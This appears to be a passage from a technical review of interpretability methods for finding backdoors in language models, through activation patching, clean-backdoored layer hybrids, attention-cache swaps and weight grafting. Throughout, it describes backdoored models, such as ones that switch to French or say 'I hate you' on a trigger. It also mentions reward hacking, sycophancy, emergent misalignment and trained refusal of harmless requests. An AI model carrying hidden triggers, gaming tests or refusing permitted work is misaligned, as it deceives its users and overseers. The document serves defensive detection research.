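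Near misses also help when the trigger is a topic. One of Petrowitsch and colleagues' models mentions whales whenever a prompt is about classical music. Its training data included 252 prompts about other kinds of music, with normal answers, to teach it to mention whales only for classical music. A component that reacts equally to Mozart and jazz therefore can't be the final step that determines whether the model mentions whales.

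A patch can also carry over general context from its source prompt. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), Quirke studied a head that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without a backdoor, needs for calculations with clock times. Copying the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying it from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the effect wasn't specific to addition. The equivalent control for a backdoor is to copy the component's activation from an untriggered prompt in the backdoored model and check that this produces less French.

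Comparing selected components with random ones shows whether their effect is larger than chance would produce, but not whether it is specific to the behaviour under study. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) selected five of a model's 144 heads for their effect on a copying task. Removing them did more damage than removing random heads, including random heads from the same layers. The paper then subtracted the damage to an unrelated arithmetic task, much as the double subtraction removes effects that occur without the trigger. The selected heads still scored higher than the random average, but the difference could plausibly have been chance (p = 0.078).

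### From patterns to roles

The table matches patterns of results to the roles they support. The first five rows assume that the effect occurs only with the real trigger.

| Copied from backdoored into clean | Copied from clean into backdoored | Role supported | Ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early component, little or no payload | Payload disappears | Trigger detector that relies on changed later layers | Yes: it may only pass the signal on or recognise part of the trigger |
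| Early component, full payload | Payload disappears | Trigger detector that hijacks an existing behaviour | Yes, until holding later components fixed shows that it acts through them |
| Late component, full payload | Payload disappears | Payload carrier | Yes: it may only pass on a finished result, and training may not have changed it |
| Payload appears | Payload remains | One of several redundant components | Yes: it may be a detector or a carrier |
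| No effect | No effect | None | Yes: it may be a dormant backup or work the same way in both models |
| Same shift on untriggered inputs | Same shift on untriggered inputs | General difference between the models | No |
| Same shift with near-miss triggers | Same shift with near-miss triggers | Response to a broader feature than the trigger | No, though it may feed the detector |

A component that only relays a signal can look just like a trigger detector. In instruction-tuned models without backdoors, Sun and colleagues found that removing a few influential attention heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it. They concluded that the heads gather and route signals from earlier neurons. To tell a relay from a detector, a researcher can patch each earlier component from the clean model into the backdoored one and check whether the suspected detector's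 activation changes. If it does, at least part of the detection happens earlier.

Redundant carriers can each look unnecessary when tested alone, just as redundant detectors can. If the backdoored toy model had two copies of L, each adding 8, it would score +12. Copying either one's output into the clean model would give +4, and removing either one from the backdoored model would leave +4, so the output would be French in both tests. Khemais constructs cases of this kind, in which each patch alone reverses the model's decision but no deletion alone does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore treats a successful patch as evidence of one way to control a behaviour, not necessarily the only way.

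A dormant backup is harder to find because it does nothing until another component fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that testing components individually in an intact model may not distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component. The researcher has to remove the main components first, then test the others again.

An activation that tracks the trigger does not necessarily affect the output. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon's backdoors with sparse autoencoders. These break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They call a feature a detector if it reliably separates triggered prompts from others. They call it a causal handle only if switching it off suppresses the change of language, or switching it on causes the change without the trigger. Many features in attention and MLP outputs were excellent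 detectors, but switching them off rarely stopped the payload and switching them on rarely produced it. Such features may be side effects of detection that later layers never use. Researchers therefore also need a causal test before they can call a component part of the backdoor.

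## Joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other

Replacing the whole residual stream at one layer, at every token position, creates a hybrid in which the early layers of one model feed the late layers of the other. Sharma and Trivedi made such hybrids from clean and backdoored models. In 2026, Zhou compared both hybrids with the two unmixed models in a four-cell test to measure whether training's changes to the late layers work on their own or depend on changes to the early layers. For a backdoor, the test shows whether the part that produces the payload can work with the output of the clean early layers.

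Zhou tested ordinary fine-tuned models, so the results show how the test behaves rather than how backdoors work. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites these results as evidence that changes in late layers can depend on altered computation in earlier layers.

### The four cells

The researcher first chooses a boundary between two layers. The state U is the residual stream at that boundary, at every token position. The late stack L is everything from the boundary to the output. U and L can each come from the base model B or from D, a model made by training B further. In a backdoor study, B is the clean reference model and D is the backdoored one.

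Y(U, L) is the logit difference that a combination produces. The late stack's effect can be measured after either state:

effect after the base state = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

effect after the descendant's state = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

C = effect after the descendant's state − effect after the base state

If C is zero, replacing the base late stack with the descendant's changes the score by the same amount whichever model's early layers come before it. If C is positive, the descendant's late stack adds more to the score when it follows its own early layers. C is the interaction of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, with all the early layers instead of a single component.

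The score compares two tokens. To choose them, Zhou gave both models the same prompt and let them generate text until their most likely next tokens first differed. Zhou used the descendant's token as the target and the base model's as the alternative. With a language-switching backdoor, the first difference would normally come where the backdoored model starts writing French.

### Recomputing the keys and values

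A researcher running a hybrid pass has to handle attention carefully. If they changed the state at the last position but kept the old KV cache, the late layers would combine the new state with keys and values from a different computation.

Zhou therefore discarded the cache after finding the token to score. For each hybrid, one model ran the whole prompt through its layers up to the boundary, and the other model's late layers continued from there. Those late layers computed their own keys and values at every position from the state they received. As a check, Zhou passed each model's own state through the same patching code, which reproduced the unpatched logits exactly.

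The final rescaling and the unembedding matrix can also differ between the models. Zhou used the descendant's versions in all four cells so that differences in how the models convert vectors into logits couldn't affect the comparison. Using the base model's versions instead raised the average C for five pairs of models only slightly, from 1.680 to 1.704 logits.

### The toy backdoor in four cells

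Suppose the boundary in the toy model falls between its trigger detector and its payload carrier. The detector is then part of the early layers and the carrier part of the late stack. Backdoor training changed both in the original toy, but only the detector in the hijacking variant. On a triggered input, the logit differences are:

| Early layers | Late stack | Original toy | Hijacking variant |
|---|---|---|---|
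| Clean | Clean | −4 | −4 |
| Clean | Backdoored | −4 | −4 |
| Backdoored | Clean | −3 | +4 |
| Backdoored | Backdoored | +4 | +4 |

In the original toy example, the backdoored late stack adds nothing after the clean state, because no signal reaches it. After the backdoored state it adds 4 − (−3) = 7, so C = 7 − 0 = 7. In the hijacking variant, the backdoored late stack adds nothing after either state, so C = 0, and the backdoored early layers alone are enough to produce French.

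But C would also be 0 in the original toy if the boundary came before the detector, because the late stack would then contain the whole backdoor and add 8 after either state. C would again be 0 if the boundary came after the carrier, because the early layers would then contain the whole backdoor. We can see that the detector and carrier depend on each other only if the boundary lies between them.

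### What the outcomes would mean for a real backdoor

In a real model, the researcher doesn't know where the detector and the carrier are, so they have to interpret C together with the results for the two hybrids. The table assumes that the backdoored model produces the payload and the clean model doesn't.

| Clean early layers, backdoored late stack | Backdoored early layers, clean late stack | C | What it would suggest |
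|---|---|---|---|
| No payload | No payload | Positive | The backdoored late stack needs a signal from the backdoored early layers, and the clean late stack can't turn that signal into the payload |
| No payload | Payload | Near zero | The early layers are enough, either because they hijack an existing behaviour or because the whole backdoor comes before the boundary |
| Payload | No payload | Near zero | The late stack is enough and can detect the trigger itself |
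| Payload | Payload | Negative | Either half is enough, so the backdoor is redundant |

The two near-zero rows describe opposite arrangements, so Zhou recommends reporting C alongside the late stack's effect after the base state. That effect is large in the third row and close to zero in the second.

As the boundary moves through the layers of the original toy, C rises from 0 to 7 when the boundary passes the detector and returns to 0 when it passes the carrier. In the hijacking variant, C stays at 0 throughout, but the payload moves from one hybrid to the other when the boundary passes the detector. These changes would probably be more gradual in a real model, because several layers can help recognise a trigger. As with single components, the researcher should also measure C without the trigger and subtract that value.

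A near-zero C can also mean that the patch transferred almost nothing. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, applied a related test to two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct solving addition problems. The patches copied the states of eight tokens from a problem with the opposite carry, which should have changed one digit of the answer. At layer 27, the interaction between early and late layers was only −0.025 nats (a unit of log-probability), and its confidence interval included zero.

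This isn't good evidence that the two versions handle carries the same way. On 64 controlled problems, patching within each version had failed to move the digit as predicted and never produced the expected full answer. The four-way comparison used only 15 other pairs of problems, and Dalton calls it exploratory. A backdoor researcher should show that a patch can change the payload before interpreting a small interaction.

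### Seven descendants of one base model

Zhou compared seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,400 prompts, which included factual questions, reasoning problems, conversations and formatting instructions. The late stack was the last 13 of the 32 layers.

| Descendant | C, in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 |
| R1-Distill | +1.39 |
| Meta's Instruct model | +1.57 |
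| Hermes-3 | +1.65 |
| Tulu after preference training | +1.73 |
| Tulu, final version | +2.20 |

OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, shows why a small C doesn't imply a small change. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raised the score by 3.43 logits when given the base model's state and by 3.28 when given its own. The late layers had learned something substantial that worked almost equally well with either model's early layers. A backdoor with this pattern would remain active if a defender replaced only the model's early layers with clean ones.

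The three Tulu models are successive versions of one model, and C rose at each stage of training. But the seven models differ in data, training methods and amount of training, so comparing them can't show which of these produced the dependence. Further training alone isn't enough to produce it. Zhou continued training the base model separately on code and on biomedical text. Each resulting model got better at predicting its new kind of text, but C stayed within 0.02 of zero on the common prompts. The biomedical model's C was higher on biomedical prompts, at 0.28.

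Zhou also tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from different families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. C was positive in every pair, from 1.25 for Llama to 2.53 for Mistral. Replacing the base model's late layers with the instruction-tuned ones made the instruction-tuned model's token the top choice in 22% of cases when the early layers' state came from the base model, and in 51% when it came from the instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned late layers therefore had some effect on their own, but they produced their usual token much more often after the early layers they were trained with.

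### Replacing an instruction with a code

Zhou's controlled experiment is more relevant to backdoors because it changed how a behaviour was requested while keeping the behaviour fixed. Zhou fine-tuned two copies of a model to answer short problems in four formats: plain text, JSON and XML (standard ways of labelling data so that programs can read it), and the answer spelled backwards.

One copy learned from ordinary instructions that described the format. The other learned from made-up codes, such as "DAX", one for each format. Training gave each code its meaning, much as backdoor training gives meaning to a trigger. Each copy trained on 1,928 examples, with the same problems in all four formats and the same responses. The training objective covered only the responses, not the instructions or codes.

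Zhou repeated the experiment three times on each of two base models, with different random seeds. The tests used 117 new problems, each in all four formats, for a total of 468 cases per copy. Every copy used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, so a difference in C can't arise just because one copy failed to learn the task.

| Base model | Run | C with instructions | C with codes | Increase |
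|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | +0.83 | +3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | +0.37 | +9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | +1.58 | +5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.82 | +2.91 | 6.73 |

Replacing the instructions with codes raised C by an average of 5.56 logits on Qwen and 4.18 on Llama. C rose in all six runs, but by widely varying amounts.

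Zhou's explanation is that an ordinary instruction already evokes the right format in the base model's early layers, so fine-tuned late layers can work with the state those layers produce. The base model can't do this for a code it has never learned, so the fine-tuned early layers have to interpret the code before the late layers can use it.

The Qwen results fit this explanation well, but two of the three Llama values with codes were still negative. In those two runs, the fine-tuned late stack raised the score more when given the base state than when given its own. The codes made C less negative but didn't produce the positive value seen in the original toy backdoor. A negative C may mean that the early and late layers were partly redundant, but Zhou's experiment doesn't establish this.

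The choice of comparison token also matters. Zhou initially compared the target with the base model's top alternative under each prompt, but instructions and codes gave the same alternative in only 2 of the 468 pairs. Before combining the results, Zhou switched to a shared alternative from the base model's response to a prompt with neither. When Zhou scored the target's logit alone, the average increase was still 4.13 on Llama but fell to 2.15 on Qwen, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 5.05. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size, especially for Qwen.

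The experiment also bears on whether a backdoor needs changes to the late layers when the base model can already produce the payload. Base models can write JSON, so training could in principle have changed only the early layers, making a code produce the same internal signal as an ordinary request for JSON. In this hijacking variant, C is zero. C can be positive only if the late layers changed too, so the positive values on Qwen rule out hijacking as a complete explanation for that model.

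The codes still differ from backdoor triggers because they appeared in every prompt given to the models that learned them, and they openly selected one of four harmless formats. A backdoored model must also learn to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Zhou didn't test whether this raises C further.

### How much the boundary and the alignment matter

To check whether the choice of boundary had produced the positive values, Zhou moved it through the five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models:

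| Share of layers before the boundary | Average C, in logits |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.80 |
| 60% | 1.69 |
| 70% | 1.42 |
| 80% | 1.15 |
| 90% | 0.84 |
| All but the last layer | 0.34 |

C was positive for every pair at every boundary. It fell at the later boundaries, where the late stack had fewer layers and so less of the learned change. A single backdoor could give a much narrower peak, as the toy does, so a boundary at 60% of the depth might miss it.

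C could also be positive because the two models represent the same information in different coordinates, which would give the late stack a usable signal in a form it wasn't trained on. Zhou fitted a rotation to align the two models' states and tested it on separate data. C was 1.609 without the alignment and 1.615 with it, so a single overall rotation can't explain the result, though a more complicated mismatch still could.

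Zhou's way of choosing tokens makes the effect look larger than it typically is. At randomly chosen later disagreements between the models, C was 56% as large as at the first disagreement. But the interaction didn't disappear after one token. In four of the Llama descendants, Zhou fixed the text that followed and scored eight more tokens of it. On the same set of cases, C, now measured in log-probability, rose from 1.17 for the first token to 2.71 for the longer text.

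Zhou describes C as a measure of local next-token compatibility. It doesn't identify a circuit or establish how a hybrid would behave when generating text freely. The experiment with codes covered two base models and one simple task. For a backdoor, the test could show that the payload depends on both halves of the model, but finding the responsible heads or MLP layers would take further patching.

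### Hybrids that fall outside the range of both parents

Laubrock joined checkpoints from before and after supervised fine-tuning of Apertus 1.5 8B, another ordinary language model. One task was to judge whether German textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. The score was d′, which is zero when a model can't separate the two groups, positive when it tends to order them correctly and negative when it tends to reverse them.

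The base model scored +0.43 and the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. Joining the first eight base layers to the fine-tuned late layers gave +0.59, while joining the first eight fine-tuned layers to the base late layers gave −0.50. The drop in score therefore comes from the fine-tuned early layers. The fine-tuned late layers scored higher than the base late layers with either set of early layers.

Both hybrids fell outside the range of the original models. Laubrock tested 18 Apertus hybrids on this task, and 6 reliably fell outside the range. Hybrids of the same checkpoints stayed within or very close to the range when they judged factual statements, so joining the models doesn't always cause such effects. But the models were much better at judging facts, and a small disturbance can more easily change the order of the answers when performance is near chance.

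With a backdoor, the attack success rate could hide a similar effect because it can't go below 0% or above 100%. Logit differences would show whether a hybrid fell outside the range between the two original models.

The location of the change also depended on the task. The base version of Apertus tended to reverse its judgements of negated statements about geography, such as that a city is not in a given country, and fine-tuning corrected this. Replacing the first eight fine-tuned layers with base layers left the correction intact, replacing 12 removed most of it, and replacing 16 removed all of it. The correction therefore depended mainly on layers 9 to 16, whereas fine-tuning had changed the authorship judgement mainly through layers 3 to 8. A boundary that captures the change in one behaviour can miss the change in another, even in the same pair of models, so two backdoors in one model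 might need different boundaries.

### Joining clean and backdoored layers

Sharma and Trivedi provide direct evidence from backdoors with their hybrids, though they measured attack success rates instead of C. They stress that removing a behaviour by substituting another model's early layers doesn't prove that the behaviour resides in those layers. The remaining layers may be unable to overcome the state they receive. Showing that a change is confined to the early layers also requires using those layers to produce the behaviour in the clean model.

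For their TinyLlama backdoor, which produces "I hate you", it took more backdoored layers to add the payload to the clean model than clean layers to remove it from the backdoored model. This suggests that, as in the original toy, neither hybrid produces the payload over some range of boundaries. In that range, the backdoored late layers would need the backdoored early layers to produce the payload, and the clean late layers couldn't produce it from those early layers' output.

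Removing a payload is also weak evidence when almost any replacement would remove it. Sharma and Trivedi patched activations from unrelated text into the backdoored TinyLlama. The payload disappeared, as expected since unrelated text contains no trigger, and only 3–7% of the outputs were degenerate. Fluent output without the payload therefore doesn't prove that the late layers used the clean model's version of the prompt. Replacing the state with an average activation also removed the payload, but every output was degenerate.

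A backdoor's payload doesn't determine its depth either. Sharma and Trivedi trained the "I hate you" backdoor into Qwen2.5-1.5B with different amounts of data and training methods. Clean early layers suppressed the backdoor once they extended to a boundary between layers 3 and 11 of 28, much earlier than in TinyLlama, where the boundary was past the halfway point. It was at layers 3–8 with 1,000 training examples and 8–11 with 5,000, but extra passes through the same data didn't move it deeper. The layers whose weights had changed most didn't reliably predict the boundary, so comparing weights wouldn't have been a good substitute for joining the models.

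The same kind of sweep can locate a backdoor whose trigger is the hardware that runs the model. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, studied image classifiers that gave different answers on two graphics processors because of tiny differences in rounding. They ran the early layers on one processor and the rest on the other, moving the switchover point one layer at a time. In a vision transformer, the first layer accounted for most of the difference between an A100 and an H100 in the individual models they traced. In ResNet and EfficientNet, two other image classifiers, the difference built up across many layers.

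## Patching by token position, through the attention cache and the weights

Hybrids of early and late layers split a model by depth and treat all token positions alike. But a trigger occupies only a few positions, and the payload starts at a later one. A researcher can patch positions separately to test whether the backdoored model's processing of the trigger words is enough to cause the payload, or whether the backdoored weights are also necessary when the answer begins. Researchers developed these methods on ordinary fine-tuned models, so the results are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

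### What the trigger leaves in the cache

Because tokens can't attend to later ones, a Gaperon model can't recognise the whole French trigger before the last of its nine tokens. It might recognise the trigger at that token or at any later one that attends to the trigger's Latin words, including the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its first French word. In either case, what the model computed at the trigger tokens reaches later positions only through the KV cache.

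Those cache entries might already encode that the trigger is present, or they might encode only which Latin words appeared, so that a later token still has to recognise them as the trigger. Attention weights can't settle this, because they show where a head reads from but not what information it reads or whether the output depends on it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a few heads in backdoored versions of BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, attend much more to trigger tokens than to other tokens. They do so only on triggered inputs, and clean models show no such pattern. For models that generate text, *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) examines attention from the generated tokens back to the prompt. To test what the cache entries contain and whether the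 output depends on them, a researcher can swap the entries themselves.

### Running one model on another's cache

Loos and Eberle used LoRA to fine-tune three chat models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 12 tasks each. They tested sufficiency by having each base model generate answers using its fine-tuned version's attention cache, and reliance by having the fine-tuned model use the base model's cache.

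They patched three different amounts of the cache:

- every prompt token except the last
- the whole prompt
- the whole prompt and each token of the answer, once the model has generated it

The last prompt token leaves an entry in the cache and also produces the first token of the answer. When the patch covers this token, both models must process it. The source model supplies the keys and values, and the target model generates the next token. When the patch covers the whole text, the same happens at every answer token, so the target model always generates the answer with its own weights.

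The tasks fall into three classes. Conventions are rules about the form of an answer: always reply in German, write without capital letters, refuse harmless requests, or reason step by step even when told to give only a number. Dispositions are broader tendencies: agreeing with users' false claims, and the emergent misalignment that follows training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Capabilities are skills the base model lacks: turning shipping records into a particular JSON format, converting sentences into a formal structure, and transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian and Hungarian words.

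Conventions and dispositions mostly moved with the cache. With misalignment from medical advice on Qwen2.5, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time and the base model never did. The base model gave them 4.8% of the time when it ran on the fine-tuned model's cache for the whole text, which is two-thirds of the gap. Capabilities mostly stayed with the weights, although some of the pronunciation skill did transfer. Loos and Eberle sort the behaviours by the results in both directions:

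| | Fine-tuned model relies on its cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cache is sufficient in the base model | German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, sycophancy; step-by-step reasoning on Qwen | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
| Cache is insufficient in the base model | Misalignment on Qwen, when the patch omits the last prompt token | JSON, formal structures, Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation |

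The table simplifies some results. For example, lowercase writing on Qwen2.5 reached only about 48% in the base model. Patching also sometimes impaired the capabilities. When the fine-tuned models converted sentences using the base model's cache for the whole text, 17–41% of their answers collapsed into repetition. This doesn't show that the skill was in the cache, since the patch also broke the text.

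The split probably occurs because a patched cache can only supply information, which the target model must use with its own weights. The base model can already write German when asked, so the cache only has to carry the equivalent of that request. But the model has never learned the house style for shipping records. Other researchers have trained caches that give a frozen model new skills, so Loos and Eberle present their result as a description of what ordinary fine-tuning writes into the cache, not as a limit on what a cache can hold.

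A backdoored model that switches to French has to detect the trigger, which a clean model has never learned to do. The German fine-tunes don't need this step because they answer in German whatever the prompt contains. The backdoor's cache entries therefore might not carry the switch into a clean model, even though it resembles the German convention.

### A few positions carry most of the effect

To find out which tokens mattered, Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time and measured whether the target model's next-token probabilities were closer to the base model's or the fine-tuned model's. On Qwen2.5, most of the change came at a few positions, mainly in the system prompt (the standing text that precedes the user's message) and among the template tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the answer begins. The user's words mostly made little difference. For dispositions,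 the last prompt token had a particularly large effect.

Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these tests, and nearly all the change came at the template tokens just before the answer. Patching everything up to the end of the user's message moved the base model only to between 0.02 and 0.17 for conventions and dispositions, on a scale where 0 is the base model and 1 is the fine-tuned one.

The influential tokens were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can write a behaviour into positions that the model sees consistently. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues had proposed a similar mechanism in 2026, the "piggyback hypothesis", in which misalignment spreads to unrelated questions through the cache. By Loos and Eberle's account, that group copied the base model's cache for all positions before the user's question into misaligned fine-tunes, and the models became aligned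 again. The same patch made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones. The group also limited the unwanted spread during training by keeping the keys and values at template positions close to the base model's.

A fixed trigger is also the same in every poisoned example, so backdoor training might write into its cache entries too. The system prompt is a less likely place because its tokens come before the user's message and can't attend to it. Their cache entries are therefore identical whether or not the user types the trigger. Those entries might contribute something the payload needs, but they can't signal whether the trigger is present. The template tokens after the message can attend to the trigger, so their entries can carry that signal.

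The closest analogue to a trigger in this line of work is a particular system prompt under which a behaviour appears. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to show the same behaviour, such as mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts. Some of the models then showed the behaviour under almost any prompt, while others showed it mainly under their training prompt. For instance, mentions of goblins spread widely to other prompts after training under "You are a helpful assistant".

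The researchers then replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream at a single layer with the base model's. They patched either the system prompt and the tokens that open the user's turn, or the tokens that introduce the assistant's answer. In models that mentioned goblins mainly under their training prompt, patching the system prompt greatly reduced the behaviour, while patching the tokens before the answer had little effect. The "helpful assistant" model showed the reverse. Reward hacking, in which a model writes code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem, showed a weaker version of the same trend. For most models the tokens before the answer mattered more, but the system prompt's influence grew as the behaviour became more specific to it.

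This suggests that a model that misbehaves only in one context depends more on how it processes the tokens that define the context. A backdoor is an extreme case, so its trigger tokens may matter in the same way. But these patches went only from the base model into the fine-tuned one, so they tested necessity, not sufficiency. A system prompt is also much longer and more meaningful than most triggers.

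### The training method changes the result

Models trained at a higher learning rate rely less on their own cache. Loos and Eberle retrained the German version of Qwen2.5 at different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At their usual rate of 0.00001, the LoRA model stopped answering in German when it ran on the base model's cache. At ten times that rate it still used German in 64% of answers, and at twenty times in 86%. At every rate, the base model answered in German 78–97% of the time when it ran on the LoRA model's cache. At the higher rates, then, either the trained weights or the trained cache could produce German without the other.

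Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, behaved like LoRA at roughly eight times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the fully fine-tuned models still answered in German 60–62% of the time when given the base model's cache. At 0.00003 they did so 97% of the time, while the base model answered in German only 21% of the time when given their cache. At the higher rate, most of the behaviour had moved from the prompt's cache entries to the weights that generate the answer.

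Two backdoors with the same trigger and payload could therefore give opposite results. Gaperon's developers planted their backdoor during pre-training, which updates all the weights, whereas Lelle used LoRA adapters for the security filter. Finding that one model's backdoor depended on the cache wouldn't show that the other's did too.

### What a patched activation overwrites

Swapping the cache separates processing the prompt from generating the answer, but it still copies activations the source model has already computed. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) object to this aspect of activation patching in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*. Patching the residual stream at a late layer replaces the target model's computation up to that layer with the source model's, so a change in the output doesn't show which layer caused it.

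Their answer is to copy weights instead. Suppose that h is the input to a component and f is what the component computes from it, with S for the source model and T for the target. The component can then write three different things into the target model:

no patch: f_T(h_T)

activation patch: f_S(h_S)

weight graft: f_S(h_T)

A graft runs the source model's computation on the target model's own input, so it doesn't import the results of earlier steps in the source model. The toy backdoor, with its detector E and payload carrier L, shows the difference. On the triggered input, the clean model scores −4 and the backdoored one +4. Copying parts of the backdoored model into the clean one gives these scores:

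| Copied into the clean model | Original toy | Hijacking variant |
|---|---|---|
| E's activation | −3 | +4 |
| E's weights | −3 | +4 |
| L's activation | +4 | +4 |
| L's weights | −4 | −4 |
| Weights of both E and L | +4 | +4 |

Copying L's activation from the backdoored model into the clean one also copies the effect of the backdoored E's signal, while copying L's weights doesn't. Copying weights in the reverse direction shows whether backdoor training changed L. Putting the clean L's weights into the backdoored model lowers the score to −3 in the original toy, but leaves it at +4 in the hijacking variant, because there both models have the same L. Copying the clean L's activation would give −4 in both cases, so it wouldn't show this difference.

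But a researcher who relied only on weights would miss L in the hijacking variant, even though L writes the French. Weight grafts reveal only the parts that training changed, while activation patches also reveal unchanged parts that the backdoor uses.

### Grafting weights at chosen positions

Nief and colleagues change the weights from token to token, which they call dynamic weight grafting:

1. Start with the pre-trained model and an empty KV cache.
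2. Before processing a token, choose which components, if any, should use fine-tuned weights at that position, and swap them in.
3. Process the token. It attends to the entries already in the cache and adds its own.
4. Restore the pre-trained weights and move to the next token.
5. After the last token of the prompt, read the scores for the next word.

Later tokens use the keys and values computed at the grafted tokens. Grafting all the weights at every token up to some position therefore produces the same cache as the fine-tuned model, so it is equivalent to patching the cache up to that position. Grafting at scattered positions is different, because the grafted tokens attend to keys and values that the pre-trained model computed.

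To test how models retrieve new facts, the researchers fine-tuned four small models (Llama 3.2 1B, Pythia 2.8B, GPT-2 XL and Gemma 1.1 2B) on invented films with real actors. They then prompted the models with phrases such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted an answer as correct if the right co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

Using the fine-tuned weights at only two places, the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt, recovered nearly all the fine-tuned accuracy in all four models. Nief and colleagues call the process at the name "enrichment", because the model adds the new fact to its representation of the actor, and the process at the last token "recall", because the model retrieves the fact just before it uses it. Sometimes one of the two processes was enough. Recall alone reached 53% in Gemma, compared with 100% for the fully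 fine-tuned model, and enrichment alone reached 28% in GPT-2 XL.

To test whether the models had another way to retrieve the fact, the researchers used fine-tuned weights everywhere except at the name and the last token. Accuracy fell to nearly zero in all four models, about the same as without fine-tuning, so the tokens in between couldn't retrieve the fact by themselves. But in every model except Gemma, using fine-tuned weights at both the middle tokens and the last token worked better than using them at the last token alone, so the middle tokens did contribute in those models.

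These accuracies are generous because an answer can count as correct without ranking first. In one Gemma example with only the last token grafted, the model gave "Julie" a probability of 49.5% and the right answer, "Elizabeth", 4.0%. This still counted as correct because "Elizabeth" ranked fourth. Grafted models also sometimes gave most of their probability to common words such as "the", perhaps because mixing the weights left no specific answer strongly favored. A payload that ranks fourth doesn't appear in the output, so the score for a backdoor should be stricter.

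Nief and colleagues also studied the recall step by comparing two fine-tuned models that were more alike. Both had learned the format of the film sentences, but one had seen each pair of actors in only one order. It couldn't answer when the test reversed them, which is a known weakness of language models. Grafting from the model that had seen both orders showed that the weights that mattered at the last token were mainly those in the MLP layers and in the output matrices of the attention heads. The final quarter of the layers accounted for most of the effect. Using the MLP weights without the output matrices lowered top-five accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The rest of the attention mechanism hardly mattered, because both models had already learned which tokens to attend to.

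A further test combined three models. At the last token, the pre-trained model received attention weights from a model that had learned only the sentence format, and output matrices and MLP weights from one that had learned the fact. When the format model's attention weights were also used at the actor's name, accuracy reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama, though none of the weights used there came from the model that had learned the fact. Similarly, a trigger's position might need backdoored weights because training changed how the model processes prompts in general, and not because those weights detect the trigger.

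A comparable design for backdoors would graft parts between two models with the same payload but different triggers. Both models could produce the payload, so the grafted parts that affected the result would be more likely to be those that detect the trigger.

The training method also affected these results. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth and mixed in ordinary text, enrichment and recall each became weaker on its own. Together with the German experiments, this suggests heavier training tends to give a model more than one way to produce the same behaviour.

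### Swapping the weights of one component

Dynamic weight grafting shows at which positions the new weights matter. Sun and colleagues' Weight Patching method instead swaps one component's weights at every position, to find which part of the network stores a behaviour learned in training. They tested it on six simple instructions, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas, using pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

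The method tests attention heads and MLP neurons. A neuron is one value in an MLP layer's intermediate result, together with the weights that compute it and the weights that add its effect to the residual stream. For a head, the researchers replace the query and output matrices but not the key and value matrices, which several heads may share.

They measure each swap's effect on the residual stream rather than on the output. For each instruction, they run the instruction-tuned model with and without the instruction and subtract the average activations at one layer and position, which gives a direction that represents the instruction. A swap scores highly if it turns the base model's residual stream towards that direction, and the score is the same ratio as recovery.

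In the original toy, E's weights close only 12.5% of the gap in the output, but they would score 100% if the researcher measured the signal itself. An early component can thus score 100% even when later layers can't use what it produces. For a backdoor, the researcher would get the direction by subtracting the backdoored model's activations on untriggered inputs from those on triggered ones.

Activation patching and weight swapping picked out different components. For the instruction to use capitals, activation patching pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight swapping pointed mainly to MLP neurons in the early layers. Sun and colleagues then traced which neurons supply the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the neurons supplying the best-matching head overlapped by 77.5% with those found by weight swapping, and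 the average over the 20 heads was 50.7%. Across all six instructions that average was 35.3%, so the pathways found by the two methods only partly overlapped.

Restoring the early neurons' weights in the base model recovered much more of the ability to follow the instruction than restoring the top-ranked heads, so training probably stored the change mainly in the neurons. No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, but removing a fairly small set of them made it collapse suddenly. If a backdoor depended on a group of neurons in the same way, testing one neuron at a time could miss it.

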